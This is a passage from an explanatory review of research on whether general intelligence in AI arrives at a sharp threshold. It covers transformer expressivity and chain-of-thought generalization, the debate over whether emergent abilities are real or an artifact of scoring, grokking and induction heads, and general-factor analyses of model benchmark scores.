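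Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, offer an explanation based on sensitivity, the average number of input bits that would each change the answer if flipped. Flipping any bit changes the parity, so for 100 bits the sensitivity is 100. For majority, which asks whether at least half the bits are 1, it is only about 8, because flipping one bit changes the answer only when the numbers of 1s and 0s are nearly equal. They proved that a transformer can fit a highly sensitive function only with weights at a very steep minimum of the error, where tiny changes to the weights ruin the fit. Training makes many small, noisy adjustments to the weights, so it is unlikely to settle in such a minimum. In their experiments, the minima for parity became steeper as the strings got longer, while those for majority hardly changed.

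Altabaa and colleagues think this is closer to the real cause than any limit on expressivity, and they found other apparent failures of learning. Small transformers could not learn to say whether a given connection appears in a list from feedback on the final answer alone. They learned it when the question came before the list and the training data also labeled every connection as a match or not. In binary addition, accuracy at larger sizes varied widely between runs and was still improving with more data.

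A network's wrong answer is weak evidence that its design can't do the task. A correct prediction that a network will fail may also rest on the wrong explanation. For example, AC0 circuits can't compute parity, but that theorem is about strings whose length can grow without limit, so it can't explain why a network fails with 8 bits.

### What survives of chain of thought

Chain of thought extends what transformers can express from TC0 to Turing completeness. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) studied how much of this gain remains when a model must learn to generalize to chains of thought longer than those in its training examples. They proved that with a finite vocabulary and a standard positional encoding, an idealized learner is guaranteed to generalize only on problems in TC0, however long the chain of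 thought. So if TC0 and NC1 differ, the learner has no such guarantee for tracking five objects through any number of swaps, although a transformer with hand-set weights can do it.

The proof works because everything a counting program writes depends on the input only through a fixed number of counts. With five counts and an input of 1,000 symbols, there are at most 1,001<sup>5</sup>, or about 10<sup>15</sup>, combinations, and this number grows only as a fixed power of the input length. A TC0 circuit can therefore compute the counts and look up the final answer in a table, without any chain of thought.

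The theorem is consistent with many experiments in which accuracy falls sharply as the chain of thought gets longer. It doesn't show that every real model will fail, because real training differs from that of the idealized learner.

Kraus and colleagues trace the problem to two operations, copying and finding the latest value. Copying matters because each step of a long computation has to continue from where the last one stopped. If "swap A and B" appears ten times in a list of instructions, a model that finds its place by matching nearby text can't determine which of the ten it has reached. Finding the latest value is a problem when, for example, the chain of thought records that a memory cell contains *a*, then *b*, then *a* again, then *c*. Attention can gather all four records, but averaging them loses their order.

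Their solution to the copying problem is to give every cell of the Turing machine's tape a unique marker token, so that no two places look alike. To solve the other problem, the model writes down each change of value instead of each new value. It can then find the current symbol by counting. For a cell that starts as *a* and goes through the changes *a* to *b*, *b* to *a* and *a* to *c*, the counts are:

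| Symbol | In the cell at the start | Changes into it | Changes out of it | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| *b* | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| *c* | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In symbols, the balance of a symbol τ is

$$B_\tau = I_\tau + \sum_{\sigma \neq \tau} N_{\sigma \to \tau} - \sum_{\sigma \neq \tau} N_{\tau \to \sigma}$$

where *I* is 1 if the cell started with τ and 0 otherwise, and *N* counts the recorded changes of each kind. The current symbol always has a balance of 1 and every other symbol has 0. The order of the records no longer matters.

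With these two devices, a transformer can simulate each step of a Turing machine by writing four tokens: the machine's state, the marker of the cell under the head, a separator, and the change (or a note that nothing changed). At the separator, the transformer reads the state and marker just before it and uses all the changes recorded for that marker to compute the cell's current symbol. It can then apply the machine's rule. Kraus and colleagues proved that the idealized learner can learn this simulation for any Turing machine and continue it correctly at greater lengths. One of those machines is universal, so a single transformer could learn to run any program.

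The proof needs an unlimited supply of markers, which no real model has. But a real model can read only a limited number of tokens at once, and half that many markers would be enough. Training on short examples can still cover all the markers if the numbering in each example starts at a random marker.

A bigger limitation is that the training examples must spell out every step of the computation in the right format. The model learns to carry out a procedure somebody already knows, not to find one for an unfamiliar problem. Kraus and colleagues also acknowledge that writing a log of changes can be tricky for a real-world problem that looks nothing like a Turing machine.

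### Changing the format of the working

Kraus and colleagues tested these ideas on transformers with 25 million parameters, training them on problems of length up to 30 and evaluating them up to length 60. For parity, the ordinary chain of thought gives the running answer after every bit, so 0010100 produces "even, even, odd, odd, even, even, even". Models trained this way failed on longer strings. The new format starts with "even" and adds a word only when the answer changes, which gives "even, odd, even" for the same string. The model has to alternate the two words and stop when it has written one more word than there are 1s in the input. This only requires comparing two counts, and models trained on this format worked reliably at twice the training length.

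Markers also greatly improved the models' performance on long logical formulas. In tracking five objects through a series of swaps, models with markers generalized to about 1.7 times the training length, and did better still when they also recorded changes. In a simpler version with only two kinds of object, markers reduced copying errors and recording changes prevented most mistakes in updating the objects' positions, as intended.

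The gains were less reliable than the theorem might suggest. The results come from the best three runs for each format. When Kraus and colleagues trained on up to 50 swaps, only one run generalized, even with both devices. They suspect these models needed more training.

### Seven theories and 19 tasks

C-RASP is one of several theories about which tasks transformers find easy. Altabaa and colleagues compared seven of them on 19 tasks, including parity, majority, addition, looking up items in a list, matching brackets and finding routes through networks. They ran three kinds of test:

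- **Same size:** they trained small transformers on inputs of one size, up to 256, and tested them on new inputs of that size.
- **Longer inputs:** they trained on sizes up to 32 and tested up to 256, with 27 combinations of network size and method of marking positions.
- **Language models:** they gave five existing models, including GPT-5, three worked examples and inputs of up to size 128, with reasoning switched off.

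A task counted as easy if a model reached 90 percent accuracy at the largest size. On most tasks, accuracy was adjusted for guessing. The table gives the number of correct predictions. Its last row is for comparison and isn't one of the seven theories.

| Theory | What it assumes about transformers | Same size (of 19) | Longer inputs (of 16) | Language models (of 17) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-RASP | They can count and compare | 16 | 13 | 12 |
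| Star-free | Each part of attention picks one earlier position | 15 | 10 | 11 |
| AC0 | They resemble circuits of fixed depth without majority gates | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| BAPO | Only a little information passes from earlier text to later text | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| TC0 | They resemble circuits of fixed depth with majority gates | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| MPC | Positions exchange messages for a fixed number of rounds | 10 | 8 | 4 |
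| Sensitivity | They can't learn highly sensitive functions | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| Always predict failure | Nothing | 11 | 10 | 15 |

TC0 did slightly worse on the same-size test than a rule that always predicts failure. TC0 is an upper limit, so it can show that a task is too hard but not that training will succeed. C-RASP did clearly better than that rule on small transformers but worse on language models.

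C-RASP's predictions were also wrong for some tasks. One is to find the previous occurrence of a string's last symbol and return the symbol that came after it. C-RASP can't express this task because its attention is always spread evenly, so it can't search for a match. Small transformers learned it anyway, and in 5 of the 27 combinations they generalized to inputs eight times as long as any in training. When they had to search a second time from the new position, they succeeded only on strings of 8 symbols, and they never succeeded with three searches in a row.

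A C-RASP program for a task doesn't guarantee that a transformer will learn the task in practice either. The seven-line program for balanced brackets works at any length, but only one of 135 training runs produced a network that handled brackets nested to any depth up to the largest size. That network had no position signals, but other tasks needed them, so no single way of marking positions worked for every task.

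### From small transformers to frontier systems

The language models differed from the small transformers in which tasks they could solve. With reasoning switched off, they reliably solved only two of the 17 tasks at size 128: checking whether every bit in a list is 1, and checking whether a connection appears in a list. The small transformers had failed the connection task without extra labels, but had learned majority at every size. The language models failed majority on long inputs. Altabaa and colleagues suggest that these differences come from the training data, the way the models split text into tokens, and learning many tasks at once.

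With reasoning switched on, GPT-5 solved most of the task settings up to size 128, including parity. The exceptions were matching brackets, binary addition and a task that involved looking up three bits. Altabaa and colleagues blame the bracket failures on the answer format, which required listing every symbol that could legally come next at each point. Some binary addition answers ran out of tokens, but excluding them would not have changed the result. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so these results are a lower bound on what the best models could do when the paper came out in October 2026.

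The advice about format carries over to some extent. Kraus and colleagues tried it on three open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using ordinary numbers as markers. Worked examples with markers generally improved their answers, especially on longer problems. All three also gave the final values of a program's variables more accurately when comments in the code recorded each change, such as "9 -> 0". These models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so the effect on frontier systems could be quite different.

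Transformers can easily pass the formal threshold in theory, as the low-threshold view implies, but what they learn in practice depends on the task, the format of their intermediate steps and even how they encode positions. Some boundaries are sharp, like the one between the two patterns of *a*s and *b*s, but each applies to a particular kind of task and can move when the format changes. This evidence fits the continuum view better than a single threshold for all tasks.

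GPT-5 is a harder case for Ruthenis's view than small transformers, whose patchy results he could explain by saying that they lack the general mechanism. With reasoning, GPT-5 solves most of the kinds of task at size 128, but the same weights solve at most two without it. If GPT-5 has the mechanism, it is of little use on these tasks until the model can write out its working. If GPT-5 lacks it, a model can learn to solve a wide range of problems at greater lengths without being generally intelligent in his sense.

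## Do single abilities appear suddenly as models grow?

As language models get larger and train on more text, their loss, the average error they make when predicting the next token, falls very steadily. But scores on particular tasks have often stayed no better than guessing through several model sizes and then risen steeply. If single abilities really appear this suddenly, general intelligence might too. Researchers have argued since 2022 about how many of these jumps are real, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes their suddenness as contested.

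### Abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. They collected dozens of examples. These are five of them, with the size of model at which each ability appeared:

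| Task | Model family | Parameters (billions) | Arithmetic operations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing toxic comments | Gopher | 7.1 | 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 | 2.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | GPT-3 | 175 | 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Answering questions truthfully | Gopher | 280 | 5.0 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
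| Judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 | 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> |

The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance at the last task, which misled GPT-3's developers into suggesting that the model's design or training objective might be to blame. PaLM, which had much the same design but was three times the size, later succeeded at it.

Wei and colleagues did not think that a model must reach a fixed size before it can gain a given ability. In one experiment, training on tasks phrased as instructions made models with 8 billion or fewer parameters worse and helped only much larger ones. But another group soon produced the same ability to follow instructions in smaller models of a different type.

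### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score answers. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, and a test gives credit only when all *L* tokens of the answer are right, then

$$\text{accuracy} \approx p^L$$

This treats mistakes on different tokens as independent, which they aren't, but it is close enough to show the effect. For an answer of 20 tokens:

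| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10 | 0.0001% |
| 0.80 | 4 | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% |

The model improves greatly between the first two rows, but its score barely rises on a test that gives credit only for fully correct answers. Small tests make the improvement even harder to detect, because a model that answers one question in 1,000 correctly has about a 90 percent chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions.

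Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3 models, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. The jumps disappeared when they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers. When they kept the strict scoring but asked many more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. They also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests that many of the claimed examples came from. More than 92 percent of its emergent abilities appeared under two measures, both of which give no partial credit. Part of that share may reflect how common the two measures are. But Schaeffer and colleagues also made image-recognition networks that improved smoothly seem to gain an ability suddenly, by requiring them to classify several images in a row correctly.

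One of the two measures scores a multiple-choice answer 1 if the model gives the right option the highest probability and 0 otherwise. If that probability rises from just below that of the most probable wrong option to just above it, the score for that question jumps from 0 to 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general form of this effect, in which a hidden score rises smoothly past a fixed cutoff. But a benchmark contains many questions, and if they pass the cutoff at different model sizes, the total score will rise gradually. The total will jump only if many questions pass the cutoff at about the same size, and the scoring rule doesn't explain why they would.

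Strict scoring is sometimes appropriate, too. A computer program with one wrong token in 20 may not run at all, so the last column of the table matters more to a programmer than the first. A smooth improvement in a model can therefore produce a real jump in what people can do with it. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best measure depends on what people want, and they don't rule out emergent abilities in language models.

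### Objections to the critique

Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists thought the critique did not fully dispel the idea of emergence. Wei and colleagues had already discussed the effect of scoring in their original paper. They found that loss on six BIG-Bench tasks improved even among small models that scored no better than guessing. But they thought scoring was only a partial explanation, because it could not account for why the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning suddenly became better than random.

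*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, argues that some jumps remain even when the measure is changed, as in modular arithmetic and translation from the phonetic alphabet. It also questions the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to search BIG-Bench for jumps. The formula divides the total improvement by a typical step between one model and the next (the square root of the median squared step). Suppose four models of increasing size score 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent. The steps are 5, 10 and 70 points, so the formula gives 85 divided by 10, or 8.5, which is too low to count as emergent, although most people would call the 70-point step a jump.

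*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compares models by their loss instead of their size. On MMLU and a similar benchmark, C-Eval, scores stayed flat until the loss fell below a certain level, and then rose. The same turning point appeared with two smoother measures, one of which was the probability the model gave to the correct answer. So the choice of measure explains many of the reported jumps, but not all.

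### A jump that researchers could take apart

Sudden changes also occur while a single model is training. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. It trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs and soon got all of these right, but it failed on the rest. After about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100 percent, a delayed jump known as grokking.

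Nanda and colleagues worked out from the weights how the network does the sum. It turns each number into an angle on a circle and adds the angles, much as a clock shows that five hours after 9 is 2. A possible answer scores 1 on a circle if its angle matches that of the sum, and less if the angles differ. One circle isn't enough, because if each step of 1 turns the angle by 14/113 of a full circle, eight steps turn it by 112/113, and an answer that is wrong by eight scores almost 1. The network therefore uses five circles, with steps of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 parts in 113 of a full circle. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and one that is wrong by eight scores only about 1.4.

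Once they knew the method, they could look for it in earlier versions of the network. They removed the five circles from the network's output to see how much its performance on the training examples depended on them, and separately tested the output with only the circles kept. For the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorized answers without using the circles. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, the circles gradually took over from the memorized answers, but performance on new pairs did not improve. It jumped afterward, as training removed the remaining memorized answers. The cause seems to be weight decay, a constant pressure toward smaller weights, because the circles need smaller weights than memorization does. Without such pressure, the network never made the jump.

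The mechanism therefore changed slowly even though performance changed quickly. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) found useful internal features building up before sudden success even in networks that never went through a memorization phase. Ruthenis compares the arrival of general intelligence to grokking, and the gradual buildup is encouraging because it suggests that there would be internal signs beforehand. But Nanda and colleagues had to study the finished network to know what to measure, and their measures could not predict when the jump would come. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers typically derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier versions.

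### Learning where to look

Language models change suddenly when they acquire induction heads. An attention head is one of several units in a layer, each of which draws information from particular earlier tokens. An induction head finds the last place where the current token appeared and predicts whatever came next there. If a text has mentioned "Ada Lovelace" and "Ada" appears again, the induction head predicts "Lovelace". This works equally well for names that were not in the model's training data. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues found that models become much better at learning from the text they are given at about the time these heads form.

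Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied such changes in Pythia, a family of open language models whose developers saved copies throughout training. They used ten models at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets a network's starting weights. One task was to continue a repeating sequence of numbers. The probability a model gave to the right number stayed very low and then shot up between one saved copy and the next, usually 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. Strict pass-or-fail scoring can't explain the jump, because probability is a continuous measure. All the models with 160 million or more parameters learned the task, but some of the smaller ones never did.

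To find the cause, they took the version of the model saved just before the jump and forced as many as 16 of its attention heads to attend to the same tokens as they did just after the jump. This restored most of the missing performance, although nothing else in the model had changed. The repetition task needed at least two kinds of head, one that attends to the previous token and one that copies. The need for both may be one reason the ability appears so abruptly.

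Baherwani and colleagues then trained small transformers on artificial puzzles in which they knew which parts of the input the network needed to use. In one, each cell in a row depends on a few neighboring cells in the row before. With short rows, the networks learned gradually. With longer rows, they made no progress for a long time and then improved suddenly, and with 512 cells they made no progress in 10,000 training steps. When the researchers nudged the networks' attention toward the right cells, the networks learned at once, even with 512. In these puzzles, improvement was sudden because the networks took a long time to find the relevant inputs, and the rest of the task was easy. The researchers caution that their language models were small and the abilities simple, so larger models may acquire harder skills differently.

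### Thresholds in very small models

Even small models can show a sharp threshold in size. In *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction*, Zichao Wei (2026) trained four transformers to judge whether strings of symbols were valid arithmetic expressions. All four were perfect on strings of up to 12 symbols, the longest in training. At 50 symbols, the three smaller models, with 9,121, 23,057 and 58,401 parameters, were close to chance. The largest, with 165,953 parameters, was still perfect at 1,000 symbols.

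The successful model had learned much less than this suggests. It scored 0 percent on five-symbol strings with a single item inside two pairs of brackets, because its training data contained few nested brackets. With more nested examples in training, a model of the same size handled brackets seven deep, but its accuracy at 100 symbols dropped to 74.5 percent. The threshold also depends on the network's design. A different kind of network, in which each cell of a grid responds only to its neighbors, generalized to 1,000 symbols with 18,658 parameters.

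Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, looked for jumps during the training of a 3.6-million-parameter model that learned to write Shakespeare one character at a time. The loss fell smoothly, but between about epochs 230 and 250 several statistics of the model's writing changed together in all five runs. The model stopped producing fragments such as "yo" and began producing words such as "you", and the average length of its correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters. Hong and Hong conclude that this was a real reorganization and not an effect of scoring. Their evidence is weaker than the Pythia evidence because a word counts as correct only if every letter is right. The model also normally wrote the most probable character, so a tiny change in probabilities could change its text.

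### The same size can succeed or fail

Researchers usually train only one model of each size, so a lucky or unlucky training run can look like a threshold. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 random seeds for each model size, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models formed two groups, one that could do the longer sums and one that mostly could not. The share of successful models rose gradually with size.

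For example, suppose that models of four increasing sizes have a 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent chance of success, and that a successful model scores 90 and a failed one 0. The average score over many models rises steadily with size, from 18 to 36, 54 and 72. But someone who trains one model of each size will see only 0s and 90s, and has a 54 percent chance of seeing a single jump from failure to success. The gap between the transformers with 58,401 and 165,953 parameters could partly be due to this kind of chance, since Zichao Wei reports only one result for each size.

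These results count against both sides of the original dispute. Models still fell into two groups when Zhao and colleagues replaced pass-or-fail scoring with a continuous measure of error, so individual models really do either learn the skill or fail to. But success becomes possible at a smaller size than a typical model needs. With the width fixed, some models suddenly began to succeed at three layers, well below the depth at which most did. This resembles the low-threshold view on a small scale.

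The same thing happened with language models. Training hundreds from scratch would have cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues reset the last attention layer and the output layer of existing Qwen2.5 models and trained them further with 80 different seeds. When a tenth of the training data came from MMLU, the models with half a billion parameters split into two groups. One group scored close to 0 percent on MMLU because it had not learned to reply in the multiple-choice format. The other scored at least 25 percent, the score expected from guessing. Models three times as large consistently scored around 25 percent or higher.

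Larger models were not always more predictable. In a test of forming English questions, models with three layers mostly scored around 70 percent because they followed no rule consistently. Most models with six layers learned the correct grammatical rule and scored 100 percent, but some learned a simpler, wrong rule and scored 0 percent.

### How many jumps make a smooth curve

If models acquire skills suddenly, the smoothness of the overall loss needs an explanation. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that a model's knowledge consists of a very large number of separate skills, which they call quanta. A model either has a given skill or lacks it. Models learn the most frequently useful skills first, and each later skill is useful less often, following a power law. If the *k*th skill matters for a share of predictions

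$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}$$

where ζ is the constant that makes the shares add up to 1, then the avoidable error left after *n* skills shrinks roughly in proportion to *n*<sup>−α</sup>. With α set to 0.4, and every skill equally helpful on the predictions that need it, the figures are:

| Skills learned | Avoidable error remaining | Reduction due to the latest skill |
|---|---|---|
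| 1 | 68% | 32% |
| 10 | 31% | 1.3% |
| 100 | 13% | 0.05% |
| 1,000 | 5.1% | 0.002% |
| 10,000 | 2.0% | 0.00008% |

Each skill is learned all at once, but after the first few, no single skill visibly changes the average error. The average error therefore falls smoothly as the model grows, even though a test of only the thousandth skill would show it appearing suddenly. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, a model with ten times as many parameters learns ten times as many skills, which in this example cuts the remaining error by a factor of about 2.5.

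Michaud and colleagues built a dataset of 500 small puzzles that appeared in training with very different frequencies. As they enlarged the networks or the training set, the networks learned one puzzle after another, each quite suddenly, while the average error fell smoothly.

The pattern is less clear in real language. In Pythia models with up to 6.4 billion parameters, the error on some tokens dropped sharply at one model size, but on most tokens it fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most tokens depend on many skills at once, just as many genes influence a person's height. This could be true, but it makes the theory hard to test, since almost any curve could be a sum of enough small jumps. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory accurately predicts how fast loss falls as models grow, but usually underestimates how fast it falls during training.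 *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) describes work that supports the theory more directly by measuring loss separately for groups of examples, which reveals sudden improvements that the average hides.

### From single skills to generality

Single skills that appear suddenly are weak evidence for a sudden jump in generality, because they do not appear together. The five abilities in the first table appeared at amounts of training that differ by up to a factor of about 190. Some of that spread comes from comparing different model families, but Baherwani and colleagues also found that Pythia models that differed only in their random seed learned the same skill at quite different times.

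MMLU averages scores over 57 subjects, from mathematics to law, so a jump on it looks more like the simultaneous progress that the threshold view predicts. But the experiment with reset Qwen models suggests that the jump could come from learning the answer format. A model that has not learned to answer multiple-choice questions in the required format will fail in all 57 subjects, whatever it knows, and learning that one trivial skill can then raise all 57 scores. Simultaneous improvement is therefore good evidence of a general mechanism only if the tests do not share such a requirement.

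Learning from examples in the prompt is a better candidate for a general mechanism. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes a finding by Lu and colleagues that supposedly emergent abilities result from this kind of learning combined with memory and knowledge of language. If so, one ability underlies many apparent jumps. But models with 160 million parameters, which are far from generally intelligent, already have a simple form of this ability. This fits the low-threshold view better than the view that the threshold is near the human level.

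A supporter of the threshold view could still argue that general intelligence is a skill no model had learned when researchers ran these experiments. The quantization model does not rule this out, but it suggests that the more predictions a skill improves, the more the average loss falls when a model learns it. A skill that helped with every subject should therefore cause a visible drop in the loss curve, unless it was of little use for predicting text or the model learned it gradually.

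## Do different abilities improve together?

If general intelligence comes from a single mechanism, a model that gains it should improve at many different kinds of tasks at about the same time. Researchers have used statistics that psychologists developed for people to check whether models that do well on one test also do well on others. The correlations are even stronger among AI models than among humans, but this could have several explanations, and some important abilities have improved much later than the rest.

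### Finding a general factor

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, compared 591 language models on 12 tests. These are the correlations between three of the tests: giving the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, solving arithmetic word problems, and answering questions about passages on US history.

| | Everyday scenes | Word problems | US history |
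|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday scenes | 1 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Word problems | 0.58 | 1 | 0.67 |
| US history | 0.82 | 0.67 | 1 |

Principal component analysis looks for the one combined score that best captures the differences between models. It first rescales each test so that the scores have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. It then chooses a weight *w* for each test, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1, to make the variance of the combined score as large as possible. That variance is

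$$\sum_{i}\sum_{j} w_i\, w_j\, r_{ij}$$

where *r* is the correlation between two tests. If all the weight is on one test, the variance is 1. Equal weights of about 0.577 give 2.38. The best weights, 0.58, 0.54 and 0.61, give only slightly more. The three tests have a total variance of 3, so this combined score, the first principal component, accounts for about 79 percent of it. A second component, which mainly contrasts word problems with the other two tests, accounts for 15 percent, and a third for the remaining 6 percent.

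Factor analysis, a related method, tries to separate what the tests share from what is specific to each, including random error, so it usually gives the general factor a smaller share. Ilić and Gignac used it on all 12 tests and got 65.6 percent, compared with 40 to 50 percent in studies of people. The average correlation between their tests was 0.73, which means the first principal component would account for at least 75 percent.

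### One cause or many

The psychologist Charles Spearman, who discovered the pattern in people in 1904, thought a single underlying ability caused it. Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that a general factor can arise without such an ability. If the mind had 100 small, independent processes and each test depended on a random 70 of them, two tests would share 49 on average, so their scores would correlate at about 49/70, or 0.7. The first principal component of five such tests would explain 76 percent of the variance in scores, even though no process would be more general than any other.

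Language models have several features in common that could serve as Thomson's shared processes. They learn from much the same text, so a model that has absorbed more of it will probably know more history and more mathematics. Model size also matters. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, parameter count correlated at 0.54 with the general factor, with the steepest gains below about 10 billion parameters. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) likewise predicts that the first principal component will largely reflect model size.

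Even if Spearman's explanation were right for AI, it would not favor the threshold view, because his general ability comes in degrees. We would expect a strong general factor if a mechanism for general intelligence had switched on in some models and not others, but we would also expect one if all the models were at different points on a smooth scale.

### How general are the tests?

The choice of tests also makes the factor look stronger. Nine of Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests came from MMLU, the multiple-choice benchmark on which learning the answer format can raise scores in every subject at once. None of the 12 tested spatial ability, short-term memory or speed. The lowest correlation, 0.35, was between two groups of questions from the same elementary mathematics test. Models averaged 33 and 31 percent on these, not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing, so luck probably lowered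 the correlation substantially.

Ilić and Gignac expected the tests to form four groups, for reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialized knowledge, as human abilities roughly do. Instead, they found the general factor and one weaker factor that combined reading with knowledge. They also doubt that the general factor measures intelligence, since a test of intelligence requires unfamiliar problems and the models may have learned the relevant skills in training. They call what they found "artificial general ability" and leave open whether it is closer to intelligence or to achievement. Chollet draws much the same distinction between intelligence and skill.

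*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) similarly reports that one factor accounts for 75 percent of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten popular benchmarks. It describes this as partly a flaw in the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing.

### Has the general factor weakened?

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, argues that AI models were at their most uniform in 2023 and have since become more specialized. On five benchmarks covering general knowledge, two levels of mathematics, programming and advanced science, the first principal component accounts for 90 percent of the variance among 19 models. Krakauer then divided the models by release date and repeated the analysis without the science benchmark, for which there were fewer scores:

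| Release date | Models | Average correlation | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The last period begins with reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. Krakauer suggests that with these models, the ability to search deeply for a solution and the ability to recall a broad range of facts stopped improving together, as they had before.

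The 64 percent is very weak evidence for this. With only four models, even four unrelated tests would give a first component that explains around 60 percent of the variance on average, because scores from so few models nearly always correlate to some extent by chance. Krakauer accepts that the sample is too small to confirm a second factor.

The earlier fall from 92 to 80 percent is based on more models, and Krakauer attributes it to companies adopting different designs. But correlations also fall when models become more alike in overall ability. Suppose that each score is a model's general ability plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 3 points. If ability has a standard deviation of 10 points across models, two tests will correlate at 100/109, or 0.92. If the standard deviation of ability halves to 5 points, the correlation falls to 25/34, or 0.74, although nothing else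 has changed. The average correlations in the table fell by about the same amount, from 0.90 to 0.73. The best models' scores bunch together as they approach full marks on a benchmark, which could explain at least part of the decline.

When Krakauer instead added models one at a time to a growing pool, the first component on the four benchmarks stayed above 90 percent throughout. But pooling can inflate correlations. Later models are better than earlier ones at almost everything, so any two benchmarks will correlate if the sample covers several years, just as children's shoe sizes correlate with their vocabularies. To correct for this progress, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and kept only how far each model was above or below it. The first component on the five benchmarks dropped from 90 to 77 percent, and all ten correlations stayed positive. This is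 the best evidence in the paper that the general factor is more than a result of steady progress, though shared training data or differences in size could still explain it.

Krakauer also reports that after removing the general factor, seven of the ten correlations become negative, and concludes that models gain some abilities at the expense of others. But the negative correlations are mostly a result of arithmetic. The general factor in this case is close to a plain average of the five scores, so removing it leaves five numbers that add up to nearly zero for every model, and if some are positive, others have to be negative. Five such numbers with equal variances must have an average correlation of −0.25, and Krakauer found −0.24. The individual pairs are more informative. Competition mathematics and advanced science are still positively correlated (0.59), as are simple arithmetic problems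 and programming (0.53), which suggests at least two kinds of skill beneath the general factor.

### Ten abilities

Correlations can't reveal an ability that every model lacks. If all models score zero on a test, the scores don't vary, so they can't correlate with anything. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, avoid this problem by comparing models with people. By their definition, an AI counts as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They test ten abilities taken from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a leading model of human intelligence, and give each ability up to 10 points:

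| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The total more than doubled in two years, but the abilities did not improve together. Reasoning gained seven points and mathematics six, while three abilities gained nothing. Neither model could keep what it learned in one conversation for use in a later one. Both scored zero out of four for avoiding hallucinations, which are invented facts that a model presents as true. If a general mechanism emerged between GPT-4 and GPT-5, it did not improve these abilities. A supporter of the threshold view can reply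 that no such mechanism had emerged yet.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total score can mislead. A model with 90 points and no long-term memory would be "functionally impaired by a form of 'amnesia'". Developers often work around such gaps, for example by giving a model a very long text to read in place of a memory, or a search engine to make up for unreliable recall. Hendrycks and colleagues think these workarounds create an illusion of generality. That seems too harsh as a general rule, because people also rely on notes and reference books. But a workaround may fail on tasks that last for weeks.

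The list of abilities has its own weaknesses. Psychologists derived it from correlations among human test scores, and Ilić and Gignac's results suggest that AI abilities may group differently. Weighting the abilities equally is also a choice, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge.

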